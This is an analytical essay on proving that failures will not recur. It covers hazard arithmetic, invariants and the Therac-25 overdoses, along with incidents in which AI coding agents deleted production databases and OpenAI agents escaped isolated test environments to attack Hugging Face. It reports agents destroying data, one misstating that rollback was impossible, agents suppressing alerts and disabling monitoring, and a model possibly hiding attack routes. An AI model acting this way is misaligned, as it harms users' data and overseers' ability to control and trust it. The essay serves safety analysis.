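# Can a powerful system prove that a bad event will not happen again?

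## What it means to claim that an event will not happen again

A non-recurrence claim is a claim that an event of a stated kind will not happen again over a stated period and under stated conditions. Manufacturers and operators make such claims after serious failures, often because a regulator or customer requires one before they can carry on. The makers of AI agents now face the same demand. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that runs commands and changes files with little human supervision. The wording of a non-recurrence claim about a highly capable AI system largely determines whether anyone could prove it and what an outsider would need to check the proof.

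In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he later recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the live database and that this "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. OpenAI had to answer a similar question about preventing a repeat after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI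 models, in July 2026.

### Event type, period and conditions

Masad's "this" could refer to several types of event, some far harder to rule out than others. An event type is the description used to decide whether a later event counts as a recurrence. If the description is "Replit's agent deletes Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze", Replit could quickly prove that it will not happen again by closing Lemkin's account, but other customers would have no reason to feel safer. A broader description, "an AI agent destroys live customer data without permission", covers what customers fear, but no single company can guarantee that it will not happen again.

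Whether a later event counts as a recurrence depends on which description is used. Nine months later, in April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. This was plainly a recurrence under the wide description, but not under the narrow one, because neither Replit nor Lemkin was involved.

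A claimant can also make the claim easier by narrowing the period or the conditions. "Not in the next month" is an easier claim than "not in the next twenty years". "Not while the agent lacks access to production data" is almost true by definition, and it offers no protection once a customer grants that access. A useful claim therefore specifies the harm but not the mechanism, covers only systems the claimant is responsible for, and applies to the conditions in which people use those systems. Replit, for example, might claim that for the next five years no agent on its platform will delete production data without its user's authorisation, whatever instructions the agent receives.

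### Blocked paths and past frequencies

A causal path is a set of conditions that together suffice to bring the event about, and one event type may have many such paths. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* sets out the conditions at PocketOS as its founder, Jeremy Crane, saw them. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single call wipe a storage volume and its backups without confirmation. The backups sat on the same volume as the live data. Access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach production from the test environment. Together with one bad decision by the agent, these conditions were enough to destroy the database. With narrower permissions, the same decision would have damaged only the test environment. At Replit the data could be recovered, so the path there was different, although the wide event type covers both incidents.

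Either a causal guarantee or a forecast can support a claim that an event will not happen again. A causal guarantee shows that every causal path to the event is blocked, whatever the agent, its users or an attacker may try. A forecast projects the event's past frequency into the future.

A forecaster does not need to understand the mechanism, but the forecast depends on the future resembling the past. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) name some of the things that can break this resemblance, including changes in the environment, software updates, exposure to attackers, and state that accumulates inside the system over time. The assumption is a strong one for an AI agent if its maker keeps replacing the underlying model. A causal guarantee does not need this assumption, but whoever gives it must know every path to the event. Bloomfield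 and Rushby say that hazard analysis, the engineering discipline of looking for these paths, is not an exact science, and that many of the worst accidents in complex systems came from unforeseen interactions among components that each worked as required. The PocketOS case was somewhat similar, by Crane's account, because Railway's interface carried out a valid call and the loss came from what that call could reach.

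Repairing the cause of an event can leave other causes in place. Suppose an event has three independent causal paths, with probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5% a year. The chance that it happens in a given year is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 3.5%. If the event happens through the 2% path and engineers close that path completely, the yearly chance falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.995, or about 1.5%. The chance that the event happens again at least once in the next twenty years is then about 26%.

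Without the repair, the chance of a repeat within twenty years would have been about 51%, so the repair was worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet of aircraft significantly safer in the long run even when some repairs are imperfect. But a company that announced "we have found the cause and removed it" would be telling the truth about the incident while still facing a one-in-four chance of a repeat. The remaining paths to the event are obscure because more probable paths are more likely to be discovered first.

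The calculation also assumes that closing one path leaves the others as they were. That is reasonable for a worn bearing, but an agent that searches for routes to a goal may try another when one fails. If half of the attempts that used to succeed through the closed path now succeeded through another, the yearly probability would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and the twenty-year probability from 26% to about 40%. This is why a causal guarantee includes the words "whatever they try". Past frequencies are a poor substitute for those words because the agent produced them while the easier route was still open.

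### The arithmetic of "never"

Masad said "never", which covers unlimited time, and small probabilities behave differently over unlimited time than over a fixed period. The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of passing n years without the event is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

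If an event has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of a century without it is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. The chance falls below 1% after five centuries and keeps shrinking towards zero. Eubanks (2008) pointed out in *Survival Strategies* that anything facing a constant yearly risk of destruction, however small, has exactly zero probability of lasting for ever, whether it is a civilisation or the files on a hard drive.

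Now suppose the hazard starts at 1% and halves every year. The hazards (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …) add up to 2%, and the chance that the event never happens is about 98%, even though the hazard never reaches zero. In general, the chance that the event never happens is the infinite product of the yearly chances of avoiding it. If no single year has a hazard of 100%, this product is above zero exactly when the sum of the hazards is finite. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of human lifespan, has the same result in continuous time. If the accumulated hazard stays finite, there is a positive probability, sometimes called the cure fraction, that the event never happens.

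It is not enough for the hazard to fall. It has to fall fast enough, as the following cases show.

| Hazard in year n | Chance of a clean first century | Chance that the event never happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0 |
| 1% divided by n | 95% | 0 |
| 1% divided by n² | 98% | 98% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 98% | 98% |

In the second row, the operator improves every year and will probably go a century without the event. The event is still certain to recur eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A hundred years of observation would do little to distinguish this case from the two below it.

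Eubanks considered whether backups could make hazards fall that fast. If each copy of some data has a 50% chance of failing in any year, and its keeper adds one independent copy every year and replaces those that fail, the data has about a 29% chance of lasting forever. That chance falls to zero if there is any constant probability, however small, of an event that destroys all the copies together. PocketOS had such an event when one call destroyed its data and the backups.

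There is also some evidence that constant hazards describe AI agents fairly well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) looked at the research organisation METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. He measured each task's length by the time a human would need, and found that a constant chance of failing in each minute roughly explained how success fell as tasks grew longer. On this model, the chance of failing in the next minute does not depend on how many minutes have gone well, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about fifty seconds.

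Ord called the fit only suggestive. He did not formally compare it with rival curves, the data came from models that newer ones have since surpassed, and nobody knew whether the pattern held on other tasks. Failing a task is also much less serious than deleting a database. Still, his result is a reason not to assume that an agent's hazard will decline by itself just because nothing has gone wrong so far.

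### Safety properties, invariants and certificates

A proof that an event will not happen again tries to show that no step the system can take will bring the event about. In computer science, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided the requirements on a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the idea of safety precise. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after finitely many states, and no continuation from there can satisfy the requirement.

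"No agent deletes production data without authorisation" is a safety property, because one line in a log can show that it was violated. "Every deleted database is eventually restored" is a liveness property, which no finite log can refute, because the database might still be restored later. Replit's promise of better rollback is a liveness property until someone adds a deadline. "Every deleted database is restored within an hour" is a safety property, and a customer can hold the company to it.

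Under this definition, a finite record can permanently refute a safety property, according to *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024). But if the system keeps running, the bad event could still happen at the next step, so a clean record does not prove that it won't happen again. No general method can confirm safety for every program, even given the program's full text. People do find proofs for particular programs, using invariants.

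An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every step, so it always holds. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another takes them out. The first must never write to a full buffer, and the second must never read from an empty one. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, the invariant is 0 ≤ n ≤ b. It holds at the start because the buffer is empty. The next step is to prove that if it holds before any single step of either process, it holds after that step. This proves that it always holds, without checking the enormous number of orders in which the two processes might run. Lamport's method also requires checking that whatever one process relies on remains true after the other's steps, which matters for agents.

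A corresponding invariant for a coding agent would be that its session holds no credential that works on production data. An engineer would verify this at the start, then show that no command available to the agent can obtain such a credential. At PocketOS, the proof would have failed because the tokens were broad. Lamport's further check would require that nobody else, including a colleague or a second agent, can give the agent such a credential.

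A specification is a precise statement of what a system may and may not do. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish verification from validation in *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference on AI safety. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people concerned. A proof is a form of verification, so if the specification describes the wrong type of event, the harm can recur despite a flawless proof.

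A certificate is a finite piece of machine-checkable evidence for a claim. The prover produces it, and the verifier checks it. Because the verifier does not have to rely on the prover's honesty, certificates are useful when the prover is a company with an interest in the answer or an AI system that nobody fully trusts. The verifier must still rely on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee itself does not check. It usually includes the checking program, the hardware, and the assumption that the mathematical description matches the real system. Bloomfield and Rushby raise the same concern about automated reasoning in general. Certificates can establish that the deduction is valid, but the truth of the conclusion still depends on the choice of premises.

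### Three grades of guarantee

Evidence for non-recurrence comes in three grades, and it helps to know which one is on offer.

A proof relative to assumptions shows that the event cannot happen if the trusted base is sound. It covers every run the description allows, including runs that a hostile user provokes. The proof remains valid over time, and the event's hazard is zero while the assumptions hold, but they may stop holding. If the hazard of an assumption failing is a constant 1% a year, the first row of the table applies to it.

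A statistical bound is a claim that, given the hours of operation observed so far, the hazard is probably below some figure. It can be calculated without understanding the mechanism, which makes it tempting for systems as opaque as language models, but it requires a great deal of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby report that after n hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another n hours without a failure are only about even. For example, if all values of the hourly failure probability are treated as equally likely beforehand, the chance of n more hours without a failure is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half. Showing by tests alone that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years of operation. Similarly, *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlement, sets a target of 99% survival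 over a century, or a yearly hazard of about one in ten thousand, and concludes that a successful decade cannot by itself show that the target has been met. Even if the hazard were a hundred times higher, the chance of surviving a decade would be about 90%.

An argued case, which engineers call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the more general assurance case as a hierarchy of claims. Measurements and other observations support the lowest claims, and each step of the argument derives a higher claim from those below it, up to the main claim. An argued case can include proofs, test results and facts about how people operate the system. Its weakness is that a reader has to judge whether the list of causal paths is complete, and no machine can check that.

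The grades can support one another. If examining the design has made engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then by Bloomfield and Rushby's account n hours without a failure make another 10n likely, rather than only another n. A proof is not always worth more than an argument, because it may cover a much narrower type of event. An engineer could in principle prove that a measure like Replit's separation of databases is effective for one path. To justify Masad's "never", Replit would also have to argue that no other path leads to the data.

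## Therac-25: radiation overdoses that continued after a claimed repair

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned manufacturer. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses from it between June 1985 and January 1987. In 1985 AECL repaired what it took to be the cause of an accident and told its customers how much safer their machines had become, but four of the six overdoses happened after that repair. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could not obtain detailed information about how AECL developed and managed its software, so they inferred much of this from correspondence.

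The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a beam that could destroy tumours. It treated shallow tissue with the electrons directly, and for deeper tissue it fired them at a target to produce X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a cone-shaped filter called a flattener absorbed much of the beam. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path, either magnets that spread the electron beam or the target and flattener. In a third position, called field-light, a mirror and a lamp helped the operator aim, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The basic danger was that the machine could fire a beam at the current used for X-rays without the target and flattener in its path.

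An interlock is a device that prevents an action unless some condition holds. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software for many of the checks. One programmer wrote that software, partly from routines for older machines. In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the failures that could produce it, but left out programming errors. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but gave no justification for either figure.

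A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad was the unit of absorbed radiation then in use). The dose estimates below are uncertain because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses on different machines.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | First explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | AECL ruled out a beam that had not been spread |
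| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Faulty microswitch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | "Cause unknown" |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Electrical fault at the hospital |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 (hospital) or 25,000 (AECL) | Software fault in data entry |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Software fault in a position check |

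The Marietta patient, who lost a breast and the use of her arm, told the technician at once that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. AECL did not investigate at the time, and other clinics did not hear about the injury.

### Hamilton and the "five orders of magnitude"

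Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The treatment was only paused, so the operator could resume it with a single key. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and resuming was standard practice. She resumed four times, and the machine stopped again each time. The patient died of her cancer that November. The autopsy found that, had she lived, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation.

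AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but it suspected a brief failure in one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers hard-wired this assumed error and found real weaknesses. One wrong bit in the three-bit signal could make the position ambiguous, and the plunger that locked the turntable could extend when the turntable was well out of place. AECL changed the signal so that the computer could still read the position if any one switch failed, and added a software check that the turntable was moving as expected. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude".

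That is a factor of 100,000. In its final incident report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL admitted that it only suspected what had caused the accident. Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the microswitch had been inconclusive.

Leveson and Turner could only guess where the 100,000-fold figure came from. Perhaps AECL combined the failure probability of a microswitch, typically about one in 100,000, with that of the other interlocks. If a false position signal had once needed one failed switch and now needed two independent failures, the calculated probability would fall by about that factor. But that calculation would cover only overdoses caused by failed switches, and hospitals needed to know the probability of an overdose from any cause. Even if AECL had completely removed the risk from switches, the total hazard could have fallen 100,000-fold only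 if all other causes together had contributed no more than a hundred-thousandth of the original hazard. AECL had no evidence of that. It had left programming errors out of its fault tree, and it did not know whether a switch had contributed to the accident.

In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended a different remedy, a potentiometer to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked for the potentiometer in January 1986, citing four further turntable incidents at the clinic. AECL did not install one at that stage. The regulator had also told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment and force a full reset. AECL instead let operators resume treatment up to three times, down from five.

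The repair also led clinics to drop a precaution. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL had told users to check by eye that the turntable was in position, which was slow but did not depend on the software. After modifying the machines, AECL told users to return to normal procedures.

AECL modified the Yakima machine on 5 and 6 September 1985. In December, a patient there developed a burn in parallel stripes on her hip. The staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and even X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. When they asked AECL, it replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, after the claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". The unsupported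 claim that overdoses would not recur had led the staff, who were best placed to detect another one, to rule it out.

### Tyler: eight seconds of unnoticed editing

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescription. According to Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second burst while he was getting up to find help. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

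Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the malfunction. One reportedly said an overdose was impossible, and they suggested an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found none, and the clinic returned the machine to service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died within three weeks.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Eventually they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and they found that it depended on editing speed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast he had to type.

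The software ran several concurrent tasks that communicated through shared variables. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the following sequence of events leading to the overdose from AECL's description.

1. The operator entered "x" and moved to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard routine marked data entry as complete.
2. The data-entry routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
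3. A delay routine ran several times during those eight seconds. It looked for edits only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so later edits went unnoticed.
4. Before the eight seconds were up, the operator moved the cursor back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. Another task set the turntable for electrons, but the beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays.
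5. The program found data entry complete and moved on. Nothing in it compared the beam settings with the turntable's position.

The strong beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so the display showed too little radiation and the operator pressed "proceed". AECL corrected the program so that it cleared the flag only after setting all the magnets. AECL also added a variable that showed whether the cursor had left the command line.

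In September 1986, while the FDA was reviewing AECL's corrective plan, AECL wrote that the plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The next accident happened less than four months later, before AECL had installed the changes.

### Yakima: a counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987, an operator at Yakima rotated the turntable to the field-light position to check a patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment. The prescribed dose, including two test exposures, was 86 rads.

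Before each treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times while it waited for the machine to be ready. On every pass it added one to a variable called Class3. Any value other than zero meant that the turntable's position still needed checking. A second task read Class3 and skipped the check if the value was zero. Otherwise, it checked the position and recorded a fault if the turntable was in the wrong place.

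Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as this happened, so the program skipped the check, recorded no fault and turned on the full beam with the mirror in its path and no target. AECL corrected this by giving Class3 a fixed non-zero value on each pass.

Testing could easily have missed this fault. If the command is equally likely to fall on any pass, a tester who issued it 100 times with the turntable out of place would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing the fault.

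The two faults could each cause the same type of event independently. They were in different routines, and the Yakima fault did not require a typing error. The correction made after Tyler therefore left the counter fault in place, and correcting the counter would not have prevented the Tyler overdoses. At Tyler, the turntable was in the position the edited prescription required but the beam settings were wrong, whereas at Yakima the turntable was in the wrong position.

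Ed Miller of the FDA thought the counter had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. Leveson and Turner call this speculation, and say that no one can determine which software errors caused the Hamilton, Marietta and first Yakima accidents. If Miller was right, AECL's microswitch repair improved a part that had not caused the Hamilton accident.

### The corrective plan and its hardware barriers

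In February 1987 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective for a second time and had AECL recommend that clinics stop using it for routine treatment. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that the proposed plan could be expected to correct the Tyler faults. He could not say he was confident about the whole system, because the FDA could not find every way the software might fail.

AECL issued the fifth and final version of the plan in July 1987. It corrected both known faults, replaced the cryptic messages, made every interruption related to dose measurement end the treatment, and included 23 other software changes. It also added several barriers:

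- A hardware circuit, independent of the software, would stop the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation.
- An interlock with the bending magnet would ensure that the target and flattener were in place in X-ray mode.
- The machine would block the beam if the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions.
- A potentiometer would show operators exactly where the turntable was.

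A hardware interlock prevents the beam from running at X-ray strength unless the target and flattener are in front of it. If the interlock works, it protects the patient whether the dangerous command came from fast editing, an overflowing counter or a fault that nobody has found, whereas a software correction removes only one path to an overdose. Engineers can also check a simple circuit far more thoroughly than they can check every possible ordering of concurrent tasks.

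The Therac-20 was close to a controlled comparison. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever new students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the same software error. The students' unusual editing had been triggering it ever since the centre acquired the machine, but the protective circuits kept the beam off and no patient was at risk. This is strong evidence that the circuits protected patients from that error, though it does not prove that they would have stopped every other one.

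A barrier also has to cover every way the event can happen. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 Yakima accident. But the planned shutdown circuit read the radiation chambers on the turntable, and the field-light position had no chamber, so it is doubtful that the circuit alone would have prevented the accident. The FDA demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable as well. A turntable sensor alone would probably have missed the Tyler fault, because the turntable was in the position that the edited prescription called for.

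Hardware safeguards also depend on parts that must be trusted. When the FDA examined AECL's description of the turntable interlock circuit in April 1987, it found "high" signals where there should have been "low" ones, and vice versa. A reviewer could find that error by reading the description, but the software was harder to judge. A consultant inspected the code that spread the beam and selected its energy, and found no sequence of steps that would make it go wrong. The code was so complex that this gave little confidence, and AECL fitted computer-independent interlocks for both functions.

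Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, was more critical of numbers such as AECL's. She wrote that in 30 years of investigating accidents and reading reports of those involving software, she had always found a probabilistic assessment that had persuaded decision makers the accident could not happen. Accident files are a biased sample, because they leave out assessments that proved right. As an alternative, she offered the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or testing. The Navy had lost no submarine certified under the programme in 54 years. Such a rule would have admitted AECL's switch modifications as evidence, but not its factor of 100,000.

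### What AECL needed after Hamilton

Before AECL could justifiably claim that overdoses would not recur, it had to reproduce the Hamilton malfunction at will and show that the repair stopped it. Without reproducing the cause, AECL could say only that it had made one possible failure less likely. Hager was able to reproduce a malfunction at Tyler, using a keyboard and an operator's memory.

It also needed to search for other paths, including in the software. Still had given it a lead only weeks before Hamilton, when he asked from Marietta about a beam that had not been spread. The consultant's later difficulty with the code suggests that a search might have missed the counter anyway.

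AECL needed hardware that checked both the turntable's position and the strength of the beam, and that kept a dangerous beam from reaching the patient whatever caused it. The Hamilton clinic's consultant had recommended a sensor for the turntable's position three months before the first Yakima overdose. Until AECL installed this hardware, it had good reason to keep the visual checks and no basis for telling hospitals that the machine was 100,000 times safer.

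## OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack: what it offered as evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Over the next five months, OpenAI published far more about its repairs than AECL had told hospitals in 1985. It also had to account for a second escape in September, when a model in training reached the live internet a month after OpenAI had described its first round of repairs.

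### From the July attack to the November account

The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skills in an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, they got out, entered Hugging Face's systems and reached test solutions in its database. The attack lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. California's lawyers used that admission against the company in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,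 and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November.

On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its next model, Astra, until that work met stricter controls. It described its wider response on 18 August, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI had paused some work in which its most capable models could run code or use the internet. It had since added tighter isolation, continuous security testing and a new monitoring system, which it expected to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity". Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, stayed on hold.

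On 20 September a research model got past the restrictions on its training environment and queried an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

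OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days. It cut training off from the internet, had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The company announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A week later, news emerged that OpenAI had tested its new monitoring on the records of the July attack. On 18 November, OpenAI set out its safeguards at each stage, from training to public release, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

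### Whether September was a recurrence

Whether the event recurred in September depends on how it is defined. A model again reached the internet without permission, ten weeks after the first time, so under that definition it did. It did not recur if the event is a model attacking another company, because the model only queried a public chatbot.

OpenAI had reason to care about any escape, not only one that led to an attack. The agents had to get from their isolated environment to the internet before they could attack Hugging Face, so a model in training would have to escape before it could carry out a similar attack. Even a harmless escape is therefore evidence that such an attack remains possible. The September escape also happened after the August repairs, which had included network isolation. However, the new monitoring detected it quickly, whereas in July OpenAI had needed Hugging Face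 to tell it about the attack.

California's complaint uses a still wider event type, the loss of control over an agent. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's Attorney General that this had happened more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK pointed out that the company had reported these cases itself, and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. To calculate a hazard rate, an outsider would also need the number of test runs, because eighty cases in a thousand runs would be much more alarming than eighty in ten million. They would need the dates too, to see whether cases became rarer after August. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents known to the company.

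Some of the other cases came before the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. If they did, the July attack was already a recurrence of the event type "a model breaks into an outside organisation's systems".

### Replaying the July records

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several stages in the upgraded monitoring. Probes look for telling patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. When OpenAI ran the recorded activity from July through this system, the system alerted the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours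 before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents.

This is a counterfactual test, which keeps the record of an event fixed, changes one thing (here, the monitoring), and works out what would have happened. OpenAI's test showed that the July records contained signs of trouble and that the new system could detect them early. AECL could not show as much after the Hamilton accident, because it could not reproduce the malfunction it claimed to have repaired.

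But an alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it, and in September that took two and a half hours. At the pace of the July attack, that delay would still have left more than 27 hours to spare, but faster agents could finish before anyone responded. The replay also relies on the agents behaving as they did in the record, when the new monitoring was not in place. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta points to OpenAI's own early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Replaying recorded activity cannot test whether agents would do the same to the new monitoring.

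The engineers who built the safeguards also knew about the July attack. If they had simply adjusted the monitoring until it caught that attack, the replay would have succeeded whether the system would catch 99% of new escapes or only 10%, so its success would be no reason to believe the higher figure. OpenAI's monitoring was probably not tuned only to the July attack, since in September it caught a model that had escaped by a different route. That live alert is better evidence than the replay that the monitoring can catch escapes by new routes, although it is only one case.

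OpenAI could run a more informative replay on incidents the engineers had not seen when they built the system, and the 80 or more losses of control might supply them. If the monitoring caught all of ten such cases, OpenAI could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 26% of cases of that kind. If it caught all of 80, OpenAI could say that it misses fewer than 4%. Both figures assume that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble them, which is doubtful if future models are more capable. The test would also have to include plenty of harmless activity, because a monitor that flagged everything would pass any replay of an attack.

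### What prevents an escape and what only shortens it

Whether a safeguard prevents an event or only shortens it depends on the type of event. An alert sent after a model has reached the internet is too late to prevent the escape, but it may be in time to prevent an attack on someone else.

| Safeguard | Model reaches the internet | Model attacks another company |
|---|---|---|
| Training offline | Prevents it while the isolation holds | Prevents it during training while the isolation holds |
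| Attack tests by OpenAI's models | Help engineers close routes beforehand | Help engineers close routes beforehand |
| Monitoring | Detects it afterwards | May give a warning in time |
| Stop system | Shortens it | May prevent it if the decision comes soon enough |

Offline training comes closest to a causal guarantee. Like the hardware interlocks on the Therac-25, it is meant to block a dangerous action whatever led to it, including goals or tricks that nobody foresaw. OpenAI restricts what a model may do on its machine, separates the workload from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. The company says it does this because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (a model behaving as its developers intend) to prevent harm.

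The guarantee is only as reliable as its trusted base, which includes all the software and settings that keep the cluster isolated. OpenAI had also intended the July and September environments to be isolated. Taking a cluster offline also doesn't protect what is inside it. California alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The guarantee covers only training, because many people later use the models for work that needs the internet. OpenAI accepts that it must depend more on alignment and other controls once models have wider access.

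In the attack tests, teams of OpenAI's strongest models look for holes in this isolation by trying to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and communicate with agents they should have no contact with. During the September pause they found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in its source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version.

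The tests improve security by finding flaws that OpenAI can fix, even if they prove nothing. But when a team finds several unknown flaws in 11 days, that is also a reason to think that more remain. It would help to know how the rate of discovery changed as the search continued. A long search without a new flaw would be good evidence about attackers of similar skill, but weaker evidence about the next, more capable model. A model working covertly against its developers might also omit an attack route from its findings.

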